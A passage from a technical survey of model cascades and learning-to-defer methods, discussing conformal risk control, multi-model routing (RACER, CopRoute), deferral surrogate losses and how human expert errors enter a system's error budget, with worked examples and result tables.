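Their marginal guarantee has a weaker basis. It uses conformal risk control with a loss that can rise with the threshold on individual queries. They argue that it is enough for the *average* loss to fall as the threshold rises, but this is not true in general. For example, a network could always be right at its last layer and have 1,000 earlier exits, each reached at its own threshold and each wrong on a different random 10% of queries. Its average loss would never rise with the threshold. But with 100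 calibration queries and a 5% limit, the rule accepts any exit with four or fewer errors, so about 24 of the 1,000 would pass by luck. The network would then use an exit that is wrong 10% of the time. Real networks have few exits, and neighbouring thresholds mostly produce the same outputs, so any excess over the limit is probably small in practice.

### Switching between fast and slow reasoning

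Reasoning models can write out a long chain of steps before answering, which often improves the answer but uses many more tokens. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", treats the thinking mode as the large model and a non-thinking model as the small one. The non-thinking model answers first, and the thinking model takes over if the answer's uncertainty reaches a threshold.

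The method offers two losses. For questions with checkable answers, it counts lost answers, so calibration requires the correct answers. For open-ended writing, it measures the distance between embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the two models' texts. This loss needs no labels but is harder to interpret. Two solutions that differ only in their final number could have almost identical embeddings, so a tolerance of 0.08 does not correspond to any particular error rate.

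Fixed-sequence testing selects the threshold and guarantees, with 95% probability, that the average loss stays within the tolerance. If no threshold passes, the thinking model answers everything, and the loss is zero by definition.

| Benchmark | Tolerance for lost answers | Average loss | Queries sent to thinking model | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 3% | 2.1% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
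| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 8% | 6.2% | 22.5% | 23.1% |

These are averages over 100 random splits, using token probabilities as the uncertainty score. Choosing the threshold by its observed loss, without a safety margin, gave average losses of 3.5% and 9.6%, both over the tolerance. The tested thresholds varied widely from split to split, and the standard deviation of the token savings on MATH-500 was 23 percentage points.

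The proof requires an upper bound on the true loss that is valid at each threshold, but the bound used in the experiments doesn't quite meet this requirement. To save calls to the thinking model, the method resamples the calibration queries at random and runs the thinking model on about half of the draws. It then computes a margin from the spread of the resampled losses. This margin accounts for random variation in the resampling but not in the original selection of calibration queries, as *PAC Reasoning* acknowledges.

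With the experiments' settings and a small yes-or-no loss, the two kinds of luck contribute about equally. The margin is then too small by a factor of roughly 1.4, so a threshold whose true loss equals the limit would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%. For lost answers, the designer can avoid this problem by running the thinking model on every calibration query and using the exact binomial test.

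### A shortlist for a stronger model

The methods so far either keep the small model's answer or discard it. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead uses the small model to narrow the options. A cheap "primary" model scores every possible action, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, and shortlists those scoring within a margin λ of the top score. If only one action is on the shortlist, the system returns it. Otherwise a "guardian", which can be a stronger model or a person, chooses from the shortlist.

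Suppose the primary gives four options scores of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. With λ at 0.10, only the top option remains, so the guardian never receives the question. With λ at 0.20, the guardian chooses between the top two.

The loss is the guardian's highest score among all the options minus its highest score among those on the shortlist. It is zero whenever the shortlist includes the guardian's top-scoring option. Widening the margin can only add options, so the loss never rises with λ. Conformal risk control then finds the smallest λ that keeps the average loss within a limit α. This guarantee is marginal and relative to the guardian's scores, so a small loss doesn't make the outcome good if those scores are wrong.

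In their main experiment, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Overman and Bayati gave an option a guardian score of 1 only if the guardian ranked it first and it was correct. The average loss is the share of questions on which the guardian is right but the shortlist omits the correct answer. Calibrating this version requires known correct answers, but it directly limits the fall in accuracy. With 400 calibration questions and alpha at 10%, the rule allows at most 39 such losses. A variant that uses the guardian's raw scores needs no correct answers and gave similar results.

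The limit on accuracy also assumes that the guardian keeps the same preferences when it sees fewer options. A live language model may not.

The primary was GPT-4.1-nano, which got 55.9% of questions right on its own, and the guardian was GPT-4.1, which got 83.3%. The "full menu" columns are for an unrestricted variant, described below.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Questions sent to guardian | Accuracy, shortlist | Accuracy, full menu | Cost per 1,000, shortlist | Cost per 1,000, full menu |
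|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 28% | 62.1% | 68.7% | $0.188 | $0.206 |
| 20 points | 34% | 67.2% | 71.3% | $0.234 | $0.247 |
| 15 points | 45% | 71.4% | 74.1% | $0.302 | $0.313 |
| 10 points | 62% | 76.6% | 78.5% | $0.407 | $0.421 |
| 5 points | 79% | 80.6% | 81.2% | $0.521 | $0.525 |

*GPT-4.1 alone cost $0.620 per 1,000 questions.*

At every limit, the system lost less accuracy than allowed. With a 10-point limit, for example, it lost 6.7 points. Part of the reason is that the loss doesn't count questions that the primary gets right and the guardian gets wrong. The system's advantage over a router that picked models at random for the same money was small, between −1.1 and +3.1 points.

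The system did better with a stronger primary model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the primary and a 2.5-point limit, it matched the guardian's accuracy. The paper's text gives the cost as 40% of the guardian's, but the prices in its table give 61%.

#### Letting the guardian see everything

A shortlist can do harm because the primary may exclude the right answer before the guardian can pick it. In the unrestricted variant, the guardian sees all the options whenever the shortlist has more than one. Overman and Bayati describe the gain as roughly 3 to 6 points, but their tables show gains from 0.6 points at the strictest limit to 6.6 at the loosest, at a cost increase of 1% to 10%.

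The unrestricted variant could probably make even fewer calls to the guardian under the same limit on loss. The experiment reused the λ values calibrated for the shortlist version. The unrestricted variant can lose an answer only on questions that never reach the guardian, so its loss at any given λ is lower than the shortlist version's, and calibrating it on its own loss would allow a smaller λ.

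The shortlist makes more sense when there are hundreds of options to read, or when the two models are used for different goals. To test the second case, Overman and Bayati used 3,552 pairs of chatbot replies from PKU-SafeRLHF in which annotators had preferred one reply for helpfulness and the other for safety. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian was a rule that picked the reply whose harm people had rated as less severe. At a limit of 0.30, the average excess severity fell from 0.68 to 0.25, but the system also chose the more helpful reply less often, in 33% of cases instead of 52%.

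This is weak evidence about the trade-off because GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators about helpfulness on 52% of these pairs, which is close to chance.

### Calling several models at once

The 6% floor in the opening example comes from the 60 queries that both models get wrong. A system can lower the floor by adding models that succeed on those queries. Two recent methods limit the all-miss risk, which is the chance that every model called for a query fails.

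*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing router that predicts how well each model in a pool will do. It calls every model whose score passes a threshold, rather than only the top-ranked one, and combines their answers by voting. Calling more models never makes it less likely that at least one of them is right, so the loss changes monotonically with the threshold, and conformal risk control can calibrate the threshold to give a marginal guarantee.

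On some queries, every model in the pool is wrong. RACER handles these by adding an imaginary null model, which counts as correct exactly when all the real ones fail. If the selected set contains only the null model, the system abstains. This changes what the guarantee covers, because the loss can be zero even when every real model is wrong. Suppose all the real models would fail and the set contains the null model and two real ones. The loss is zero because the null model counts as correct. But the system abstains only when the set contains no real model, so the two real models vote and the system returns a wrong answer.

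Hao and colleagues tested a pool of seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. On CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, the risk stayed within a 10% limit. But in the main accuracy comparison, RACER's voted answers were right on at most 50.7% of these questions.

Across four benchmarks, the best version of RACER averaged 62.1% accuracy, five points more than the best single model used on all four. But on three of the benchmarks, at least one single model beat every version of RACER, and using the best model for each benchmark also averages 62.1%, with one call per query. Compared with calling all seven models, voting raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points and saved up to 59% of the calls.

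#### Accounting for shared failures

RACER scores each model separately, although models with similar training data often fail on the same queries. If the errors in the opening example were independent, both models would fail on about 12 queries (15% of 80) instead of 60.

Suppose the designer can add a third model. One candidate gets 100 of the 1,000 queries wrong, including 50 of the 60 that the other two models both get wrong. A second candidate gets 200 wrong, but only 15 of those 60. Adding the first reduces the all-miss risk from 6% to 5%, while adding the second reduces it to 1.5%, despite its making more errors overall.

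Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026), in *CopRoute*, choose models with this in mind. Their method uses separate sets of labelled queries for its main steps:

1. It puts the most accurate model first, then repeatedly adds the model that answers the most queries missed by all the models before it.
2. For each new query, it goes down this list and multiplies the failure probabilities predicted by the router, which gives an estimated chance that every model so far is wrong. It stops adding models once that estimate is low enough.
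3. It calibrates the stopping point with conformal risk control, so that the all-miss risk stays within the limit on average.

The multiplication in step 2 again treats failures as independent, but the guarantee still holds because calibration corrects for a poor estimate by calling more models. The savings come from the order of the list. Kasa and colleagues also tried adjusting the estimate for shared failures, which changed nothing in 12 of 20 comparisons and added 5.6 calls per query in one of the others.

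On the data used to build it, the list provably needs, on average, at most four times as many calls to reach the first right model as the best possible fixed list. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for every data set, assuming the computer science conjecture that P differs from NP is true. The factor of four is not guaranteed for new queries.

The experiments covered ten data sets with pools of 11 to 500 models. CopRoute needed the fewest calls on nine data sets at a 5% limit and on eight at a 10% limit. It made up to 79% fewer calls than a version of RACER without a null model, with a median of 24% fewer. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it called 12.7 of 100 models per query at the 10% limit, compared with 44.6 for RACER, though 12.7 is still a lot of calls for one answer.

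CopRoute has no null model, so a query that every model in the pool fails always counts as a miss. The miss rate therefore has a floor, as in the opening example. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, all 11 models in one pool failed together on 13.4% of queries, so no method could certify a 10% limit.

Certification also failed often where the floor was close to the limit. At 5%, only 3 of 20 random splits passed on a set of algebra problems and 8 of 20 on MuSR. As with the frozen cascades of Sun and colleagues, the guarantee doesn't limit the risk among the splits that pass.

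#### A right answer in the set is not a right answer returned

A low all-miss risk means that at least one called model is usually right. But the user normally receives only one answer, and the method for choosing it can select a wrong one. If two of three models make the same mistake and the third is right, a majority vote returns the mistake even though the all-miss loss is zero.

Kasa and colleagues measured the difference on MMLU by returning the answer of whichever called model the router rated highest:

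| Method | Models called per query | Right answers returned | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopRoute, 5% limit | 7.75 | 80.4% | $3.41 |
| CopRoute, 10% limit | 2.99 | 81.0% | $1.90 |
| RACER without null model, 10% limit | 5.64 | 80.2% | $3.55 |
| All 11 models | 11 | 80.2% | $4.47 |
| Best single model | 1 | 81.4% | $1.43 |

With the 10% limit, the all-miss risk is at most 10% on average, yet 19% of the returned answers were wrong. Tightening the limit to 5% added almost five calls per query and nearly doubled the cost, but the returned answers got slightly worse. The best single model was cheaper and more accurate than every certified method, but it could not be certified because, used alone, it misses on 18.6% of queries.

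The all-miss guarantee is useful when answers can be checked, for example by a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. The system can then call the models one at a time and stop at the first answer that passes. If the check is always correct, the chance of ending without a right answer is the all-miss risk of the whole list of models.

Without such a check, the designer has to bound the error of the returned answer, which is again the system error. This means fixing the selection rule in advance and counting its wrong answers on calibration data. In the MMLU experiment, that would support a promise of roughly 20% error, whatever the limit on the all-miss risk.

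## What does learning to defer guarantee?

The cascades described so far use existing models and calibrate the rule for deferring queries. Learning to defer trains that rule on past queries, using both the right answer and the answer of the expert, who can be a person or a larger model. The training objective counts the expert's mistakes as well as the model's, so it targets the whole system's error. The main theorems show that training leads towards the best available rule, but they don't establish how often that rule is wrong.

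### The best rule for one query

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the model and expert together. With an added cost c for asking the expert, it is

deferral loss = E[ 1(model answers) × 1(model wrong) + 1(expert answers) × (1(expert wrong) + c) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cost c is in units of one error, so c = 0.05 means that asking 20 times is as bad as one wrong answer. With c = 0, the deferral loss is exactly the system error.

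To find the best rule, take a single query x. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer is right, and q(x) the probability that the expert's is. If the model answers, the expected loss is 1 − p(x). If the expert answers, it is 1 − q(x) + c. Deferring is better when

q(x) − c > p(x)

The choice on one query doesn't affect the loss on any other, so applying this rule to every query gives the lowest total loss. When the model answers, it should give the answer most likely to be right.

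With a confidence threshold, the decision to defer depends only on p(x). Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about a chest X-ray, and the threshold is 80%. The cascade defers to a radiologist who is right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on images like this one. Deferring raises the chance of an error from 30% to 40%, and the hospital also pays for the reading. A threshold on p(x) matches the best rule only if every query that should be deferred has a lower p(x) than every query the model should keep. This always holds when q(x) − c is constant, but it can fail when the expert is better at some queries than others.

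### Training with a surrogate loss

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) exactly, so the rule has to be learned from examples. Minimising the deferral loss directly is impractical because the loss counts whole errors. A small change to a network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. When a decision does change, the loss jumps. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and should lead to the same decisions.

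Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For a task with ten classes, the network has 11 outputs, which it converts into positive shares s that add up to one. The surrogate loss on one training example is

−log s(right answer) − 1(expert right) × log s(defer)

The first term is small when the right answer has a large share, and the second is small when "defer" has a large share. The second term applies only to examples that the expert got right.

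To see why this works, suppose a query has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the expert is right 80% of the time. Averaged over many such queries, the three log terms have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, which gives 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" correctly gets the largest share, because the expert is right more often than the likelier answer is.

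The surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the resulting decisions match those of the best rule. But the proof assumes that the model can represent any function of the input and that training minimises the loss exactly over the whole population. A real network trained on a finite sample satisfies neither condition.

Mozannar and Sontag's own experiments show that this matters. They simulated data with two groups, an expert who was good at one of them, and a model limited to a linear boundary between classes. The best strategy was for the model to specialise in the other group. Over 200 trials, one variant of the loss scored an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than a system that trained the model and a predictor of expert accuracy separately. The consistent loss only matched that system.

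The successful variant ignores the right answer on examples that the expert gets right, so it is not consistent. If the model is right 90% of the time and the expert is independently right 50% of the time, the model's answer has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "defer" has a weight of 0.5, so the variant defers to the expert even though the model is more accurate.

Another experiment used real human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated expert gave a randomly chosen annotator's answer and was right 95.2% of the time. The learned system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the separately trained one. However, the learned system deferred 48% of the images and the separately trained one only 21%, so some of the gain may come from deferring more often.

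#### Training the model before the deferral rule

*Staged* learning trains the model first and the deferral rule afterwards, while *joint* learning trains both together. The designer of a cascade of commercial language models usually can't retrain them to suit the expert, and so has to use staged learning. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) studies how much worse staged learning can perform than joint learning.

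For yes-or-no tasks, the flexibility of a set of classifiers can be measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For any such set, there is a population and an expert for which staging adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate. With d = 9, staging adds at least 10 percentage points. This lower bound is tiny for a large network, which suggests that tailoring the model to the expert matters most when the model is simple.

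Staging also uses data more efficiently, because the first step needs only the correct answers, and the expert labels only the examples used to learn the deferral rule. In both approaches, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess error allowed, so halving that error takes about four times as many examples.

### What the consistency theorems promise

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the loss to several experts. Each expert has its own cost between 0 and 1, which can combine a penalty for errors with a fee. The network has one "defer" output per expert, and the best rule picks the action with the lowest expected cost. With no fees, this means using the model or expert most likely to be right.

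They also prove a stronger kind of guarantee, which takes account of the models that a designer can actually train. If H is that set of models, there are three properties a surrogate loss can have:

- *Bayes-consistency*: as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest value over all possible functions, the deferral loss does too.
- *Realizable H-consistency*: if some model in H has zero deferral loss, then the model in H with the lowest surrogate loss also has zero deferral loss.
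- *An H-consistency bound*: for every model in H, a formula limits the excess deferral loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss. Excess means the amount above the best model in H.

Only the H-consistency bound applies before training has fully succeeded. For the logistic surrogate, which includes Mozannar and Sontag's loss as a special case, it becomes

excess deferral loss ≤ √2 × (number of experts + 1) × √(excess surrogate loss)

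provided that H contains a model with the lowest surrogate loss of any function. With one expert and an excess surrogate loss of 0.01, the limit is 0.28, or 28 percentage points if asking is free. To bring it down to 2.8 points, training has to reduce the excess surrogate loss to 0.0001.

An operator can't turn this bound into an error rate for a finished system. The excess surrogate loss depends on the loss of the best model in H, which is unknown. The bound also doesn't limit the error of that best model. If the best combination of model and expert is wrong on 12% of queries, even a perfectly trained system will have a 12% error rate.

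If H is more limited, the bound has an extra term, the minimizability gap. This is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single model in H can achieve and the lowest average loss possible if a different model from H could be used for each input. When the surrogate's gap is large, the bound stays loose even after perfect training.

#### When a perfect combination exists

Because of this gap, an H-consistency bound does not imply realizable H-consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that the earlier surrogates for several experts lack realizable H-consistency. Even if some model in H could predict on some inputs and defer the rest to the experts without any errors, training on those surrogates could produce a different model that makes mistakes.

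The reason is easiest to see with one expert. When the expert is right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss rewards the network for giving a large share of the probability to the right answer and also for giving a large share to "defer". The loss is lowest when each gets half, so the network uses capacity on queries that it could leave to the expert.

When the expert is right, the loss in the 2025 surrogates depends only on the sum of the right answer's share and the share for deferring. The network can bring the loss to zero by either answering correctly or deferring, so it can specialise. When the expert is wrong, only the right answer's share counts. With two or more experts, the proof of realizable H-consistency excludes the logistic form of the loss but covers several others, and Mao and colleagues also prove an H-consistency bound for one of these.

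However, realizability is a demanding condition, because zero deferral loss requires a system that makes no errors and never pays to ask an expert.

#### Consistent losses in practice

A system trained with a consistent loss can still be less accurate than the model alone. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) tested two consistent losses on classifying skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, with up to ten simulated experts. On skin lesions and galaxies, the system trained with the softmax loss, an extension of Mozannar and Sontag's, was less accurate than a single classifier. This did not happen with the one-vs-all loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each expert.

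Verma and colleagues trace the difference to the estimates of how often each expert is right. The softmax shares must add up to one, so an error in one estimate spreads to the others. If ten experts are each right 95% of the time, the exact solution gives each "defer" output a share of 9.05%, which a formula converts back into 95%. If training makes one of those shares one percentage point too high and the class labels' total share one point too low, the formula gives 118% for that expert and 106% for the other nine.

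In simulations with 4 to 20 experts, the average calibration error was about 2 percentage points for one-vs-all and 4.5 for softmax. But softmax was more accurate with 20 experts, so better calibration didn't always mean better decisions.

### From a learned rule to a certified rate

To put a number on the error rate, the designer needs a further step after training, or a different method. The options limit different quantities:

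| Method | What it limits | Type of limit | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the learned rule and test its cutoff | System error, accepted-error risk or deferral rate | High-probability | Independent queries from the same population; unchanged expert |
| Accept only when a prediction set has one label | Accepted-error risk | Marginal | Exchangeable queries |
| Post-process under a constraint | Deferral rate, errors on one class, or differences between groups | High-probability, with a margin | Independent queries; accurate probability estimates for some constraints |
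| Choose a calibrated set of experts | Right experts left out of the set | Marginal | Exchangeable queries |

The first method treats the learned rule like any other confidence score. The designer freezes the network, uses the difference between its "defer" output and its highest class output as the score, and tests cutoffs on held-out calibration queries, just as for a single handover. To certify system error, the designer needs the expert's answer on every calibration query that at least one tested cutoff would defer.

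The designer can certify the deferral rate without labels, because this only requires counting deferrals. To show with delta = 0.1 that a frozen rule defers at most 20% of queries, the designer can run it on 1,000 fresh queries and check that it defers no more than 183.

The second method, from *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), does not train a deferral rule. It accepts the model's answer when the model's prediction set contains exactly one label, and otherwise picks an expert based on the kinds of mistakes each has made. As with a single stage of Conformal Cascade, accepted-error risk is at most the rate at which the prediction sets miss the right label. This limit does not cover the expert's mistakes.

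### Limits on expert use and other constraints

A hospital may have only enough radiologists to read 20% of its scans and want the highest accuracy possible within that limit. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) solves this problem and several others. Its method first estimates probabilities such as p(x) and q(x), then adjusts the decision rule on separate validation data.

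For the expert budget, the best rule is to defer when

q(x) − k > p(x)

for a fixed number k. Each deferral uses the same amount of the budget and improves the chance of a right answer by q(x) − p(x). The hospital should therefore defer the scans with the largest improvements until it reaches 20%, and k is the improvement at which it stops. (If deferring helps on fewer than 20% of scans, k is zero.) The budget thus acts as a price, in the same place as the cost c in the original rule.

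When many queries look identical to the system, a fixed rule must defer all of them or none, even if they make up 30% of all scans. Choosing which groups to defer within the budget is then a version of the knapsack problem, and Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. A randomised rule avoids this difficulty because it can defer part of a group, such as two-thirds of it.

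The same approach can limit errors on one class, for example by allowing the system to miss at most 5% of actual cancers. The rule penalizes each possible action in proportion to its chance of missing a cancer. For a deferral, this is the radiologist's chance of missing it, so the limit covers the human's mistakes as well as the model's. The system can always meet such a limit by diagnosing cancer more often, but this causes more false alarms.

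Fairness constraints also have to apply to the whole system. In Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech experiment, the classifier's false-positive rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the simulated expert's gap was 3 points. Combining the two by comparing their confidence produced a gap of 44.9 points.

#### How firmly the limits hold

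For a single constraint, Charusaie and Samadi prove that the limit holds on new data up to a margin, with high probability over the validation data. The margin shrinks roughly like

(√(log n) + √(log(1/delta))) / √n

where n is the number of validation queries. With delta = 0.05, this expression is about 14 percentage points for 1,000 queries and 1.6 points for 100,000, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. A designer with a few thousand queries is better off using the method to choose a rule and then testing that rule on fresh data.

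The limit on deferrals is more reliable than the limit on missed cancers. The deferral rate can be observed directly, so poor estimates of p(x) and q(x) lower accuracy but don't push deferrals over the limit. The method computes the rate of missed cancers from estimated probabilities, and errors in those estimates add to the margin. A final test that counts actual misses would avoid this.

The reported experiments concern fairness. One used COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, with human predictions for 1,000 cases. The method produced smaller differences between racial groups than two earlier approaches, but it was not necessarily more accurate when fairness was not a concern. The other experiment used US census income data. The system stayed within its limits on test data, but the expert was simulated.

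#### Why labelling each case "defer" or "keep" loses information

Charusaie and Samadi prove that a classifier trained on labels showing which training examples the system should have deferred may not generalize to new data, however many examples there are.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 300 training cases that the system cannot distinguish. The designer labels a case "defer" only if the radiologist was right and the model was wrong.

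| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist right | 100 | 100 |
| Only the model right | 200 | 0 |
| Both right | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Cases labelled "defer" | 100 | 100 |
| Errors if the model answers all | 100 | 200 |
| Errors if the radiologist answers all | 200 | 100 |

Both hospitals have the same labels, 100 "defer" and 200 "keep", but hospital A should rely on the model and hospital B on the radiologist. Any method that uses only the labels must treat the two hospitals the same way, and will make twice as many errors as necessary in one of them.

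The argument applies only to methods that reduce each case to a single label. Mozannar and Sontag's loss avoids the problem because it uses the right answer and the expert's correctness separately. A model trained with it can still overfit, which is a different problem.

### Choosing a set of experts

When asking several people at once costs little, a system can defer to a group and take a vote. Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose the group. Their system ranks the experts by their estimated chance of being right on the query and adds them in order until the sum of these estimates reaches a calibrated cutoff.

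The group is meant to include the best expert, the one most likely to be right, with probability 1 − alpha. But calibration data show only which experts were right, so the procedure is calibrated to include those experts instead. It tends to choose groups that are too large, especially when weaker experts sometimes guess correctly. A second version uses conformal risk control to limit the average share of correct experts left out, and it produces groups much closer to the ideal size.

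Neither version bounds the error of the final answer. A query that every expert gets wrong doesn't count against the limit, because there is no correct expert to leave out. Even when the group includes a correct expert, the others can outvote them.

Verma and colleagues tested the vote on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, each of whom was perfect on some classes. When only one or two experts were perfect on a class, the calibrated groups reached about 90% accuracy, compared with less than 80% for a vote among the five highest-ranked experts. With three or more perfect experts, the two methods did equally well. Alpha was 10% in these tests, but it doesn't limit the error rate, so the error rate of about 10% is a coincidence.

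### Learning while the experts change

All these methods learn from a fixed data set and assume that the same experts remain available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its system handles one query at a time, either predicting a class label or deferring to one of the experts then available, and updates its rule after each query.

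The method also learns less from each query than an ordinary training method. When it answers a query itself, it observes only whether that answer was right. When it defers, it observes whether the chosen expert was right and what the consultation cost, but nothing about the other experts. To keep learning about every option, it sometimes picks an action at random, with a probability that starts at 50% and later falls as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of queries so far. Over 100,000 queries, that amounts to about 3,200 random choices, some of which are class labels given as answers.

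The guarantee limits *regret*, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. That strategy may also defer to the available experts, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often it is wrong. After T queries, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(B × N^(3/2) × ρ + 1) × T^(2/3)

where N is the number of classes plus experts, B limits the size of the model's weights, and ρ limits the size of the inputs. Regret per query therefore falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many queries. With four classes and three experts, and both B and ρ set to 1, the expression is still about 0.42 per query after 100,000 queries, before any hidden constant. A bound of that size says little about a system that has to be right 95% of the time.

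The theorem requires linear models and a surrogate loss whose minimizability gap is zero. The experts' reliability may change over time, but the sequence of queries, costs and available experts can't depend on the system's random choices.

Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order √T, when one action clearly dominates on every query. A class label's score is its probability of being right, and an expert's score is 1 minus their expected cost. The dominant action must have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score. The class labels' scores add up to 1, and an expert can score at most 1, so an expert can't have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if a class label dominates and the experts are almost useless, which excludes the cases where deferral is worth learning. With 10,000 queries, for instance, the experts' scores must add up to about 0.01 or less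 on every query.

In the hardest experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts, whose knowledge and availability changed. It mostly deferred to experts who were right, and its accuracy rose over time. However, this run used a different update rule from the theorem's and explored more, making about 6,100 random choices.

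## What changes when the last stage is a human?

Learning to defer allows for an expert who makes mistakes. Many systems that end with a person and carry a formal guarantee instead assume that the person is always right. Under that assumption, deferred queries never produce errors, so system error equals accepted-error risk, and the designer only has to limit the models' mistakes.

### When the expert counts as correct

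*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses this assumption to label data sets at lower cost. A researcher might have 10,000 news articles and want to record the political leaning of each. A model labels every article and attaches an uncertainty score. The method finds an uncertainty cutoff, and the researcher keeps the model's labels below it and pays an expert to label the remaining articles.

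The guarantee limits the share of *all* items whose final label differs from the expert's. With a 5% limit, up to 500 of the 10,000 labels may be wrong. The cutoff is set as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the data set and buy expert labels for them.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the drawn items that the model got wrong and would have kept. Use this count to compute an upper bound on the error rate over the whole data set.
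3. Move up from the lowest cutoff and stop at the first one whose upper bound exceeds the limit. The expert labels every item from that point up.

With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, a cutoff meets a 5% limit if the model made at most 38 such errors. Candès and colleagues also let the user sample some items more often than others and reweight the results, which can tighten the bound.

The search stops at the first failure, so the argument for fixed-sequence testing applies here too. The true error rate exceeds the limit with probability at most 5%, even if the method tests thousands of cutoffs.

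The only randomness is in the draw, which the researcher controls, so the guarantee needs no assumption that the items are exchangeable or independent. But it covers only this data set, and a new batch of articles needs a new draw.

Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each data set with a 5% limit. GPT-4o labelled the three text collections, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled the ImageNet photographs. The table compares the method with a fixed rule that keeps every label whose uncertainty is below 10%.

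| Data set | Model alone, wrong | Expert labels saved | Error rate met in 95% of runs | Saved by fixed rule | Error with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

The fixed rule exceeded the 5% limit on two of the four data sets. On the other two, it saved more labels and made fewer errors than the tested cutoff, because the tested method has to collect labels for its random sample and leave a safety margin. But a researcher can't tell beforehand whether the fixed rule will stay within the limit on their data.

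The savings also depend on how well the uncertainty score separates right labels from wrong ones. The model's overall error rate was similar on misinformation and ImageNet, but the method saved three times as many labels on ImageNet. GPT-4o's scores were its own stated confidence. When it reported less than 10% uncertainty on a text label, it was wrong 14% to 17% of the time.

Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a media bias task. It saved 42% of expert labels, compared with 14% and 8% when the models were used separately. They trained a new uncertainty score at the same time, which may account for some of the gain. These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably save more.

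The 5% limit applies to the average error over all labels, both the model's and the expert's, and the expert's labels are counted as correct. If the model supplies only 14% of the labels, about 36% of those can be wrong without exceeding the limit.

### The human's share of the error budget

If the expert also makes mistakes, they use up part of the error budget:

system error = accepted-error risk + deferred share × human error rate on deferred queries

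If a cascade defers 20% of queries to people and they get 8% of those wrong, their mistakes add 1.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. A 3% target then leaves 1.4 points for the models. Since the models answer 80% of queries, their selective error rate can be at most 1.75%.

Deferring more queries doesn't necessarily help, because it also increases the human's contribution. Here is an invented but plausible example with a 3% target:

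| Queries deferred | Human error rate on them | Human contribution | Left for the models | Highest selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.2% |
| 20% | 8% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.75% |
| 40% | 6% | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 3.0 points | 0 | 0% |

The human error rate decreases from the top of the table to the bottom because a stricter threshold adds easier queries to the deferred group. The number of human mistakes still rises, and at 60% deferral those mistakes use up the whole error budget.

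The designer has to measure the human error rate on deferred queries, since it can differ from the person's overall error rate. Suppose the system's error limit is 3%, and a reviewer errs on 4% of all queries but on 8% of the 20% that the cascade defers. A designer who used the 4% figure would set aside 0.8 percentage points for the human and allow the models 2.2. The human would actually contribute 1.6 points, so the true system error could reach 3.8%.

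Queries that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In Jung and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with each other less often on the pairs of chatbot answers where the cascade abstained. But a query can be hard only for the model. If someone tells a robot to "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the robot has to guess which one, but the speaker knows.

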